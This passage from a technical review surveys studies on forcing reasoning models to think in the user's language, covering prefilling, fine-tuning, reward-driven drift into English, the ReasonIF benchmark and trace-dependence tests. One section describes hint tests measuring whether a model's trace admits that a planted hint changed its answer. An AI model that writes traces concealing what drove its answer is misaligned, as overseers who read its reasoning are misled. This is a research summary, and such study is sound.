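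The model wrote in English for nearly all the French questions and in Chinese for most of the Japanese ones. Because langdetect might confuse Chinese with Japanese, which share many characters, Qi and colleagues asked native speakers to check traces requested in Japanese that it had labelled Chinese. All the labels they checked were correct.

A shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation, because French is far more common than Bengali or Telugu in models' training data. Using a larger model doesn't fix the problem either. Qi and colleagues saw the same failure in French with the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

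For some languages, compliance depended heavily on the language of the question. Requests for German reasoning succeeded 96% of the time on German questions, but only 7% of the time on Bengali or Thai ones. Requests for Russian succeeded at least 80% of the time in every question language. A match rate for German is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the language of the questions.

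### What the uncontrolled baseline contains

Distilled-R1-32B scored 8.5 points lower on AIME with prefilled traces than in a baseline where just over half the traces had lapsed into an unrequested language, almost always English or Chinese. If those traces were more accurate than the ones in the requested language, they raised the baseline score, and the reported loss understates the difference between reasoning in English and reasoning in, say, Thai.

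A rough calculation shows by how much. The opening raised the match rate from 46.3% to 97.9%, so it changed the language of about 51.6% of the traces. Suppose that it had no effect on the accuracy of the rest. The whole loss then comes from the traces that changed language:

8.5 = 0.516 × (*b* − *a*), so *b* − *a* ≈ 16.5

where *b* is the accuracy of those traces when they lapsed and *a* is their accuracy when the opening kept them in the requested language. On this estimate, moving 100 traces from English or Chinese into the requested language costs 16 or 17 correct answers, about twice the reported average. The same division gives 22 to 25 points for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and both Skywork models.

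The calculation assumes that the opening moved no traces out of the requested language and did not itself lower accuracy. An odd first sentence might lower accuracy even when the language stays the same, in which case the language accounts for less than 16.5 points. Working out *a* and *b* separately would require the further assumption that all languages are equally hard. That would be false, because the traces that already matched include nearly all the requests for English, Chinese and Russian.

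A company that adds the prefilled opening for all its users would expect a loss of about 8.5 points, if their languages and questions resembled the benchmark's. The larger figure is the better estimate for a Japanese speaker whose model now reasons in Chinese, because the opening would change the language of almost every trace.

### Fine-tuning on 100 or 250 traces

Qi and colleagues then tried training. They took maths problems from LIMO, a small training set, with step-by-step solutions by the full R1, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translate them into Japanese, Thai and Telugu. For each language, they fine-tuned one copy of Distilled-R1-7B on 100 translated examples and another on 250, using a low learning rate to limit forgetting. They then asked all six models questions in all eleven languages, with an instruction to reason in the language of their fine-tuning examples. The table gives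 averages over the question languages for no fine-tuning, 100 examples and 250 examples, in that order.

| Reasoning language and test | Match rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, AIME | 41.5% → 76.4% → 65.0% | 14.6% → 4.9% → 9.0% |
| Japanese, MGSM | 58.6% → 64.8% → 77.9% | 50.7% → 46.4% → 42.9% |
| Thai, AIME | 29.1% → 99.6% → 91.9% | 18.6% → 4.6% → 8.0% |
| Thai, MGSM | 71.5% → 97.6% → 98.3% | 47.9% → 36.7% → 45.5% |
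| Telugu, AIME | 15.8% → 99.6% → 100% | 24.3% → 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Telugu, MGSM | 94.6% → 99.6% → 99.9% | 31.7% → 5.5% → 7.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to bring the match rate close to 100% in Thai and Telugu. The paper reports a rate of about 80% for Japanese, which is near the AIME result, but the rate was 61.6% on GPQA and 64.8% on MGSM. Accuracy fell in every case.

Fine-tuning on 100 Telugu examples cut the model's accuracy on MGSM in Telugu from 31.7% to 5.5%. Before fine-tuning, the model already wrote 94.6% of its traces in Telugu when told to, and afterwards it wrote 99.6% in Telugu. Nearly all of the 26-point loss must therefore come from the training rather than the change of language.

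The GPQA results suggest that the fine-tuned models lost accuracy at least partly because they often failed to give a readable answer. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The Telugu models scored 3.0% and 1.6%, so most of their traces can't have ended in a readable choice. The scoring program looks for an answer in a box, and a model that repeats itself, runs out of tokens or omits the box scores nothing. Running out of tokens is a particular risk in Telugu. In the experiments by Yong and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model used an average of 5,445 tokens to reason in Telugu about grade-school problems, compared with 2,108 in English. The Japanese and Thai fine-tunes also scored far below 25% on GPQA, so unreadable answers probably explain some of their loss too.

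Translation errors may have added to the loss of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini translated both the training traces and the AIME and GPQA questions, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they only spot-checked the translations. A mistranslated question lowers accuracy whether or not the reasoning language is controlled, but errors in the training traces affect only the fine-tuned models.

More examples did not reliably help. Going from 100 to 250 training examples lowered the match rate on AIME and GPQA in both Japanese and Thai. The model trained to reason in Japanese recovered from 4.9% to 9.0% accuracy on AIME, but almost 90% of the gain came from questions in German, Bengali and Telugu, where it had largely gone back to reasoning in other languages. On German questions, the share of Japanese traces fell from 72.8% to 28.3% while accuracy rose from 6.7% to 20.5%. On Japanese questions, where 98.9%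 of the traces were in Japanese after 250 examples, accuracy stayed at 4.4%.

These averages mostly concern people who ask in one language and want reasoning in another. For native reasoning, the results were as follows:

| Question and reasoning language | Match rate, AIME | Accuracy, AIME | Match rate, MGSM | Accuracy, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 73.3% → 93.3% → 98.9% | 8.3% → 4.4% → 4.4% | 93.5% → 99.2% → 99.7% | 50.0% → 51.6% → 46.1% |
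| Thai | 39.5% → 100% → 100% | 14.5% → 5.6% → 6.1% | 88.5% → 99.3% → 99.9% | 50.0% → 47.2% → 54.0% |
| Telugu | 54.4% → 100% → 100% | 8.9% → 0.0% → 0.6% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 24.4% → 10.8% → 10.1% |

On school-level problems in Thai, the larger fine-tune produced Thai traces almost every time and slightly increased the number of correct answers, but on competition problems it reduced that number by more than half.

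The model card for lightblue's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-Multilingual* shows a similar divide between languages. The company fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model for about ten minutes on traces in many languages, then tested it on five questions in each. In Japanese and Thai, all five traces were in the right language, and the model answered three questions correctly in Japanese and four in Thai. In Telugu, three traces were in the right language and no answer was correct. Five questions are too few to measure accuracy, but like the larger test, these results suggest that the model was too weak in Telugu for a brief fine-tune to help.

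Qi and colleagues caution that fine-tuning on at most 250 examples may not carry over to languages with very little training text or with markedly different word structure and spelling. They had more data available, since the translated sets that shanchen released contain 817 problems per language. Later work with far more training data considerably reduced the loss of accuracy.

### Four ways of forcing a language on s1

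Yong and colleagues worked with s1, a series of models made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 1,000 English reasoning traces. Before this training, the Qwen models replied in the language of the question, even when the solved examples in the prompt were in English. Afterwards they reasoned mostly in English. The switch took 1,000 traces here and as few as 100 in the Thai and Telugu experiments, so a model's reasoning language seems far easier to retrain than its ability to reason in that language.

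The s1 models still quoted the original question. In one trace about a robe that needs two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white, the model copied a Japanese phrase, asked in English what "その" ("that") referred to, and worked out that the white fibre was half of the blue. At least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's traces were purely English for the four languages examined, and most of the rest quoted a phrase and interpreted it in this way. A Japanese reader would therefore need English to follow the reasoning.

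The group tried four ways of making the model reason in the language of the question:

- A translated "Wait", added once the model had finished reasoning in English, to make it continue in the other language.
- A system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's question, written in the target language and telling the model to think and answer only in it.
- A prefilled opening, the translation of "Okay, let me try to figure this out", followed later by the translated "Wait".
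- All of these together.

Their baseline was better defined than that of Qi and colleagues, since they used the combined method to keep the model reasoning in English. Both sides of the comparison therefore had added text, and they differed in the language of the trace. The test was MGSM, with up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. Results for the 32-billion-parameter model were as follows, with English, German, Spanish, French, Russian, Japanese and Chinese as the high-resource languages, and Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai as the low-resource ones:

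| Method | Match rate, high-resource | Match rate, low-resource | Accuracy, high-resource | Accuracy, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | – | – | 91.2% | 80.8% |
| Translated "Wait" | 30.4% | 0.2% | 91.3% | 81.7% |
| System prompt | 71.4% | 6.2% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| Prefilled opening | 99.4% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 75.7% |
| Combined | 99.7% | 96.6% | 90.5% | 73.4% |

The paper defines compliance as a share of tokens, but the per-language figures are all multiples of 0.4%, which is one question in 250. It therefore seems that each trace was given a single label, so the figures are probably comparable with match rates.

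The translated "Wait" and the system prompt preserved accuracy in the low-resource languages mainly because they rarely changed the language the model reasoned in. When the combined method did change it, the model lost 7.4 points of accuracy in those languages and less than one point in the others. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 8.5 points in the low-resource languages and 1.3 in the others, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 9.2 and 2.4. A French or German speaker with school-level problems could therefore get a readable trace with almost no loss of accuracy.

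The low-resource average also combines very different results. With the combined method, the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 91.6% to 89.2% in Thai and from 72.4% to 58.4% in Swahili. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 22.8 points in Swahili and none in Thai.

As in the other study, the prefilled opening strongly influenced the reasoning language but did not guarantee it. After a Thai opening, 20.4% of the largest model's traces were mainly in Chinese. After a Swahili opening, 43.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model's traces were mainly in English, and adding the system prompt cut this to 18.4%. Larger models did not always follow the language instruction more often. Across all eleven languages, the system prompt alone produced the requested language in 70.5% of the smallest model's traces, compared with 47.7% for the largest model.

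On MGSM the two groups' results broadly agree. The prefilled opening lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter models by 4.2 points in Qi and colleagues' test and by 2.4 in Yong and colleagues'. For the 32-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose by 1.5 points in the first test and fell by 1.8 in the second. The much larger losses on AIME therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems more than a disagreement between the studies. The s1 results also support the assumption in the mixture calculation. When the requested language was English, the 32-billion-parameter model scored between 94.8% and 96.4% with every method, so the added text did little harm by itself, at least on easy problems.

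### Question language and reasoning language apart

Yong and colleagues also tested the 14-billion-parameter model on every pairing of question language and reasoning language. Reasoning in English scored highest on average, at 84.4%, but French, German, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese were all within 2.5 points. Thai averaged 80.7%, Bengali 78.9%, Telugu 71.5% and Swahili 67.3%. Even for questions in Chinese, which is common in Qwen's training text, reasoning in Chinese scored no better than reasoning in English.

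The pairings show how much of the difficulty in Swahili lies in the trace:

| | English reasoning | Swahili reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| Swahili question | 59.6% | 44.4% |

Accuracy fell 10.4 points when only the reasoning was changed to Swahili, and 34.8 points when only the question was. As with GPT-3 in 2022, the model mainly had trouble with the question, and reasoning in English recovered only part of the loss. The figure for Swahili questions with Swahili reasoning is uncertain because the paper's separate comparison of methods gives a different figure, 36.8%, for what seems to be the same condition.

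Reasoning in a low-resource language also took more tokens. Averaged over the question languages, the model used 1,466 tokens to reason in French, 4,151 in Swahili and 5,445 in Telugu. Reasoning languages that took more tokens tended to have lower accuracy (correlation −0.81). In the combined condition, the 32-billion-parameter model's output averaged 7,036 tokens for Telugu, close to the 8,000-token limit on its reasoning, so the limit probably cut many traces short.

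### Beyond maths

The questions in XReasoning all have a number or a letter as their answer, and Qi and colleagues say they don't know whether the loss would carry over to open-ended work or to fields such as law. Yong and colleagues went a little further with Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from business to medicine. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model's usual behaviour with the combined method:

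| Language | No forcing | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| French | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Chinese | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| Japanese | 83.0% | 80.2% |
| Bengali | 75.7% | 69.8% |
| Swahili | 55.6% | 49.9% |

As in maths, accuracy fell little or not at all in German and French, and by about 6 points in Bengali and Swahili. Results for single subjects were erratic. In German, native reasoning raised accuracy by 3 points in business and lowered it by 5 in the humanities. Judging by the percentages, each language had about 58 business questions and 102 humanities questions, so these differences amount to two and five questions.

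## June to October 2025: language control under harder problems and further training

By May 2025, a prefilled opening or a few hundred training examples could change the language of nearly every trace. Keeping it there is a separate problem, because three kinds of pressure can pull a trace out of the requested language:

- task difficulty, since a model that complies on school arithmetic may lapse on competition problems
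- further training that rewards only correct answers
- content that pulls the model another way, such as a misleading hint or a user who disputes a correct answer

Researchers have measured the effects of difficulty and training, but there is almost no evidence on hints and push-back.

### Training that rewards only correct answers

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, used GRPO to train small models on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, which GPT-4o had translated from English into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. Each model was trained on questions in only one of these languages, and in the main runs the reward ignored the language of the response. The group measured accuracy on the translated test problems and the share of words in the responses that were in the question's language. They identified each word's language by its script and left out formulas. Because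 this measure is a share of text, it isn't comparable with a match rate.

The table shows selected results before and after training. HyperCLOVA-X is a Korean-centred model from Naver, and OLMo 2 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Question language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% |
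| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 97.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| HyperCLOVA-X 1.5B | Korean | 60.7% → 63.2% | 98.6% → 98.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Chinese | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Chinese | 49.7% → 83.3% | 81.2% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 83.0% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 90.8% |

In the Ukrainian run, Llama's responses switched to English between training steps 100 and 250, a change Park and colleagues call cross-lingual collapse. Accuracy rose sharply over the same steps. Little of the 17-point gain can have come from better maths, because accuracy on the English versions of the problems rose only from 80.2% to 80.8%. The model had mostly learned to answer Ukrainian questions by reasoning in English.

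OLMo 2 7B's results on individual problems show the same pattern. Before training on Chinese questions, the model solved 35.8% of the problems only when they were in English. After training, that share fell to 9.9%, and the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%.

Under the GRPO formula, a reward that ignores language can still change the language a model reasons in. In an invented example, a model solves 54% of Ukrainian questions when it reasons in Ukrainian and 71% when it reasons in English, and one response in eight is in English. The average reward is then about 0.56, with a standard deviation of about 0.50. English responses have an average advantage of roughly (0.71 − 0.56) / 0.50 = +0.30, and Ukrainian ones −0.04, so training makes English more common. Once half the responses are in English, the average advantages are about +0.18 and −0.18. Training therefore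 continues to favour English until almost no responses are in Ukrainian.

Park and colleagues conclude that collapse is worse in languages with less training text. Llama 3.2 fits that pattern across its three languages, but the other models don't. Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian even though it solved 75.4% of the problems in English and only 39.7% in Ukrainian, while both OLMo models stopped reasoning in Chinese, which has far more training text than Ukrainian. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the language. A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid collapse either, since OLMo 2 collapsed at both sizes.

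Even without a collapse, some English remained. One Korean response about the cost of a lemon tree had Korean sentences but English step headings such as "Annual Revenue". A Korean reader could still follow most of the working.

### What a language reward preserved

The group tried three ways of keeping Llama 3.2 3B's responses in Ukrainian. The first was DeepSeek's language reward at half weight, so a response entirely in Ukrainian earned an extra 0.5. The second gave a fixed bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words were Ukrainian and the response was longer than ten words. The third left the reward unchanged, but discarded any sampled response that was at least half English and drew another.

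| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Proportional reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Fixed bonus | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Discarding English responses | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |

All three prevented the collapse, but the resulting models scored 7.1 to 8.8 points lower in maths than the model that was free to use English. They still scored 8 to 10 points higher than before training, so training with a language reward kept about half of the gain while the model wrote mostly in Ukrainian. More of its working was in English than before training, when the share was about 2%.

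DeepSeek had found no comparable loss of accuracy in maths when it tested a language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. But its training data was mostly in English and Chinese, and rewarding a model for staying in a language does little harm to accuracy when the model already reasons well in that language.

### Harder training problems

Korean looked stable in Qwen2.5 1.5B until the group added harder problems from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection. They also trained a copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning on Korean translations of worked solutions to the same easy and hard problems.

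| Training in Korean | GSM8K accuracy | Korean words | MATH500 accuracy | Korean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, easy problems, 1,000 steps | 42.3% | 94.3% | 25.7% | 88.0% |
| GRPO, easy and hard, 2,000 steps | 47.5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning, easy and hard | 42.5% | 96.8% | 30.9% | 94.5% |

The two GRPO rows differ in training length as well as difficulty. After 1,000 steps on the mixture, the responses were 89% Korean on GSM8K and 69% on MATH500, about 5 and 19 points lower than after equally long training on the easier problems. Most of the drop came in the second 1,000 steps. Harder problems probably speed up the drift away from Korean, and longer training then completes it.

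Supervised fine-tuning kept the responses in Korean because every example was in Korean, but accuracy on MATH500 was 15.8 points lower than with GRPO. That gap reflects the training method as well as the language, so it overstates how much reasoning in Korean lowers accuracy.

Park and colleagues also describe collapse as largely irreversible. Their evidence is that the Korean share fell steeply when one of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models went through a further round of GRPO on Korean questions. They mention no language reward in that run. If there was none, the run repeated the conditions that cause collapse, so it is weak evidence about whether a language reward or Korean examples could undo it.

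### ReasonIF and compliance inside the trace

In October 2025, researchers at Together AI and Stanford published *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a broader test of whether models follow instructions about their reasoning. It paired each of 300 maths and science questions with one of six types of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON (a structured data format), write only in capitals, or use no commas. The questions came from five sources, ranging from GSM8K to AIME and GPQA. A program checked whether each trace followed its instruction.

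The group ran every item twice on six open models, first applying the instruction to the trace, then having the model write out its reasoning in the visible answer and applying the instruction there. Average compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. Qwen3-235B, the most compliant model in both versions, scored 25.0% in the trace and 78.7% in the answer. The models could therefore follow many of these instructions, but did so much less often in their traces.

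Together AI's *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025), a post about the benchmark, includes an example that may explain part of the gap. The models were told to reason only in Spanish about the angle between two lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the answer of 45 degrees in English, then ended its trace with "Let's produce Spanish reasoning then final answer," applying the instruction to the visible reply instead of the trace. GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reasoned in Spanish from the first word.

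Kwon and colleagues tested whether unclear wording caused the noncompliance by telling three models explicitly which markers enclose the reasoning. Compliance did not change noticeably. But none of the three was a gpt-oss model, so a clearer instruction might still have helped in the Spanish example.

Compliance was also lower on harder material. Across the five question sources, accuracy and compliance were positively correlated for each of the six models. The correlation averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.99 for gpt-oss-20b. Adjusting for trace length lowered the average to 0.62 and R1's correlation to 0.10.

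With five sources per model, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and two of the six correlations did. All six models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would provide. The correlations also pool all the instruction types. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found a similar pattern in maths, where training for long reasoning often made models worse at following instructions, especially in longer outputs.

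Qi and colleagues provide the stronger evidence on how difficulty affects control of language in particular. Their 32-billion-parameter model followed the language instruction on nearly all school problems but on fewer than half of the AIME problems.

### The language items on their own

Language was the easiest of the six instructions to follow. No model produced a compliant trace for JSON or capitals, but every model scored at least about 27% on language. That minimum may reflect no control at all, because 14 of the 52 language items asked for English, and a model that always reasoned in English would score 26.9%.

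The English items inflate higher scores too. If a model gets all 14 of them right, its compliance on the other 38 is

(52 × score − 14) / 38

A reported score of 50% would then mean that the model followed 12 of the 38 requests for another language, or 32%.

DeepSeek-R1 followed all 52 language instructions, including the 11 requests for French. No model exceeded 25.0% overall, or 75 of the 300 items, so R1 can have followed at most 23 of the 248 other instructions. A plausible reason for the difference is that DeepSeek gave R1 a language reward during training but no similar reward for using JSON or capital letters.

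The result conflicts with the finding by Qi and colleagues that R1 reverted to English when asked to think in French. They mention this in a footnote without figures, so the size of the disagreement is unknown. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model that complied three times in four would get all 11 French items right only about 4% of the time. But the two tests differed in several ways:

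- **Model version.** Both groups tested the full R1. DeepSeek released an update in late May 2025, as Qi and colleagues were publishing, and Kwon and colleagues do not specify which release they used.
- **Questions.** ReasonIF uses English questions, many of them easy. Qi and colleagues mainly studied AIME problems in eleven languages.
- **Instruction.** ReasonIF gives its instruction in English and forbids any other language. Qi and colleagues wrote theirs in French and asked the model to always think in French, without ruling out other languages.
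- **Sampling.** Qi and colleagues always took the most probable next token, while Kwon and colleagues sampled with some randomness.

Any of these could matter. English questions alone are not enough, since the distilled 32-billion-parameter model wrote in English every time it received an English AIME question with a request for French. Testing both instructions on the same release and questions would show whether the wording was responsible.

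### Retries and a small fine-tune

Kwon and colleagues also told models when their traces had broken the instruction, then gave them the question and their previous reasoning for one more attempt. Average compliance rose by 16.6 points, and by 23.7 for R1, but no model reached 45%. The score could not fall, because the group kept every trace that had complied the first time. The gain was largest for the word limit, partly because second traces were often shorter, so the average is weak evidence about language control.

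The group then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 238 examples covering all six instruction types. They made these from the model's own traces, using rules for the simpler instructions and GPT-4o to rewrite traces into other languages. Overall compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, improving for every instruction type, including language, except the word limit. Accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73, a difference of about 12 questions that could be chance. Training on a further 715 examples raised overall compliance to 0.44 but lowered accuracy to 0.68, a drop less likely to be chance.

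### Training on small corrections in 2026

In November 2026, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues returned to ReasonIF in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, testing Qwen3-32B, which dates from April 2025, and Nvidia's newer Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. Before any extra training, Qwen scored 44% on the language items and Nemotron scored 27%. If both models got the English items right, Qwen followed about 9 of the 38 requests for another language and Nemotron followed none.

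Their training method corrects a trace at the point where it first goes wrong. For example, if the model is told to reason in Chinese but starts in English, GPT-5, acting as an editor, replaces the first English word with a Chinese one, and the model continues from there. If it lapses again, the editor makes another correction, up to ten times. The model then trains on the corrected words, which average fewer than two tokens per correction, while a penalty keeps the rest of its writing close to the original model's. This is much like prefilling the opening, except that the model learns to produce the opening itself.

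The editing can use a fixed set of traces or new ones sampled as the model improves. Yakovleva and colleagues compared both versions with GRPO that used compliance as the reward, and with fine-tuning on complete traces. The first three columns show compliance with language instructions only. The last column shows Qwen's accuracy on 400 olympiad-level maths problems with no instruction about the reasoning.

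| Training | Qwen, ReasonIF | Nemotron, ReasonIF | Qwen, new prompts | Qwen, olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 27% | 5% | 61% |
| Complete edited traces | 78% | 73% | 33% | 61% |
| Complete GPT-5 responses | 94% | 93% | 99% | 43% |
| GRPO | 100% | 27% | 100% | 60% |
| Edits, fixed set | 98% | 92% | 98% | 57% |
| Edits, new traces | 99% | 95% | 93% | 59% |

GRPO worked perfectly on Qwen but had no effect on Nemotron, probably because Nemotron almost never reasoned in another language when asked, so there were no compliant traces to reward. Editing avoids this problem because it creates the compliant text. Training on GPT-5's responses also taught both models to comply, but it lowered Qwen's score on the olympiad problems by 18 points. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between how GPT-5 and Qwen reason.

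Qwen lost at most 4 points with the other methods. The tests didn't request a language, so these figures measure how much general ability Qwen kept after training on all six instruction types, not how accurate it is when it reasons in Hindi or Arabic.

### Misleading hints and push-back

A standard hint test starts with a multiple-choice question that a model has already answered. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the experimenters ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is chosen at random from the options the model didn't pick. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) requires the trace to show that the model relied on the hint. A trace doesn't count if it mentions the professor and then shows the model working out the answer independently.

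These tests measure whether a trace reveals what influenced the answer. As of December 2026, no published test appears to combine misleading hints or user push-back with different reasoning languages. It is therefore unknown whether a model reasoning in Swahili is easier to mislead than the same model reasoning in English, or whether an English objection from the user would make it switch to English in its next trace. The retry experiment in ReasonIF includes a user complaint, but the complaint supports the original instruction.

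The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who cut reasoning traces short or inserted errors into them in several languages to see whether the final answer changed. They found that models depended on their traces to different degrees. But inserting an error tests whether a model uses its reasoning, and a model that uses its reasoning faithfully can still accept a false hint from the user.

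There is better evidence that the language of the question can draw a model away from the language it was asked to reason in. In the AIME experiments by Qi and colleagues, models asked to reason in German nearly always did so when the question was in German, but rarely when it was in Bengali. An English document or a quoted English message in a Swahili conversation might have a similar effect, but the experiments varied only the language of the whole prompt.

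## October 2025 to January 2026: why reasoning outside English scores lower

By autumn 2025 several groups had found that making a model reason in the language of the question often lowers accuracy, but a lower score doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. A model that gets a Telugu problem wrong may have misread the question, reasoned badly in Telugu, failed to use a sound trace, or run out of tokens. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one stage at a time:

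| Possible cause | Test | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the question | Reason in English, and add a correct English translation of the question | Accuracy rises |
| Weaker reasoning in the language | Keep the question and change the language of the trace | Accuracy is lower than with English reasoning |
| Poorer use of a finished trace | Translate the trace into English and ask for the answer | Accuracy rises |
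| Token limit | Allow a longer trace | Accuracy rises |

### Swapping traces between languages

The broadest set of tests came from Zhao and colleagues in October 2025. They ran eight models on MGSM and on MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in 15 languages, and measured consistency and faithfulness as well as accuracy. Consistency between two languages is the number of problems a model solves in both, divided by the number it solves in at least one. If a model solves 60 problems in German and 60 in French, and 45 of them are solved in both, its consistency is 45/75, or 0.6. Leaving out Swahili and Yoruba, consistency averaged 0.565 for pairs of Indo-European languages and 0.551 for other pairs, so it made little difference whether the languages were related.

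To find out how much depends on the trace, they took finished traces that Distilled-R1-14B had written for MGSM problems in one language and inserted them after the same problems in another. The model then had to answer at once. They did this with traces written under a plain instruction, with traces written after a prefilled opening, and with English translations of the latter from Google Translate. The prefilled traces, which were mostly in the language of the question, gave these results:

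| Question | Trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 88% |
| Chinese | Telugu | 40% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 28% |
| Telugu | Chinese | 87% |
| Swahili | Swahili | 26% |
| English | Swahili | 33% |

With a Chinese trace, the model did almost as well on Telugu questions as on Chinese ones. A finished trace normally states its result, so the model could copy the answer without understanding the Telugu. The swap therefore mainly measures how often the traces in each language reach the right result, and Telugu traces seldom did. The question still had some influence, since accuracy with Telugu traces was 12 points higher after a Chinese question than after a Telugu one, perhaps because the model could sometimes correct a bad trace when it understood the question.

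The model usually answered more accurately from Swahili and Telugu traces after they were translated into English. Translation adds no new reasoning, so the model must have been failing to use some of what it had written. This is the most direct evidence that the model uses a finished trace less well outside English, although Google Translate may also have clarified garbled sentences. Even in English, these traces led to lower accuracy than traces originally written in widely used languages, so much of the problem was their content.

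### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Zhao and colleagues inserted errors into traces by changing a number in the last sentence. For example, the tennis-ball trace might end in "5 + 6 = 12". The table shows how often the model then gave the false number as its answer.

| Model | English | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1 7B | 56% | 71% | 59% | 53% | 51% |
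| Distilled-R1 14B | 26% | 54% | 62% | 59% | 28% |
| Distilled-R1 32B | 12% | 59% | 61% | 60% | 40% |
| Distilled-R1 70B | 24% | 7% | 56% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 20% |

They conclude that models rely on their reasoning traces more in other languages than in English. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models fit that conclusion, but the smallest model here copied about as often in English as in Swahili, and the largest model copied least often in Chinese.

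A model that rejects a false number can still rely on the rest of the trace, since the earlier sentences contain the correct working. Qwen3-32B almost never copied the false number in English, yet its accuracy fell by 76 points when the experimenters removed the last third of the trace. In Telugu, removing the last third raised accuracy by 22 points for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model and 9 for the largest, so the ends of those traces were apparently lowering accuracy.

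A year later, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found that the kind of question matters too. They tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to write long reasoning traces, in eight languages. On questions of knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite shifted the model's confidence in 4% of its English answers and 35% of its Yoruba answers. On maths and logic, the models did not consistently rely more on their written reasoning in languages that made up less of the training text. The researchers' explanation is that models rely on their written reasoning when they can't recall a fact. Only 35% of the Yoruba responses were usable, against 97% of the English ones, so the Yoruba result describes a selected group of responses.

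The reasoning a Yoruba speaker reads is more likely to have determined the answer, but any mistake in it is also more likely to make the answer wrong.

### When the answer is already formed

In January 2026 members of the same Munich group tested how much of a trace a model needs before it can give the right answer (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*). They ran the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Distilled-R1 models on MGSM and on translated AIME problems, both in eleven languages, and prefilled the opening of each trace to keep it in the language of the question. They then cut the trace at every 10% of its sentences, starting from 0% (every 5% for AIME), closed it, and made the model give a number.

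A correct early answer is uninteresting if the visible text already contains it. They therefore calculated a score that discounts such cases:

score = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*

where *a*(*r*) is accuracy when the model sees a fraction *r* of its trace, and *g*(*r*) is the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible part. If the model gets 60% of problems right at the halfway cut, and the answer is already visible for a quarter of those, that point counts for 0.45. The 32-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

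| Test | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On school problems, the model could often give the answer before it appeared in the reasoning trace. In English, French and Chinese, it solved about a fifth of these problems with no reasoning trace. On competition problems, it could almost never answer early in any language.

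Liu and colleagues describe this hidden reasoning as weaker in languages with little training text, but part of the difference is that the model solves fewer Swahili problems. The area under the accuracy curve, without the discount, was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. In the October experiments, the same model with the same kind of opening solved 96% of the full problems in English and 49% in Swahili. Dividing each area by the share of problems solved gives about 0.78 for both languages. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it suggests that when the model can solve a Swahili problem, the answer forms about as early as in English.

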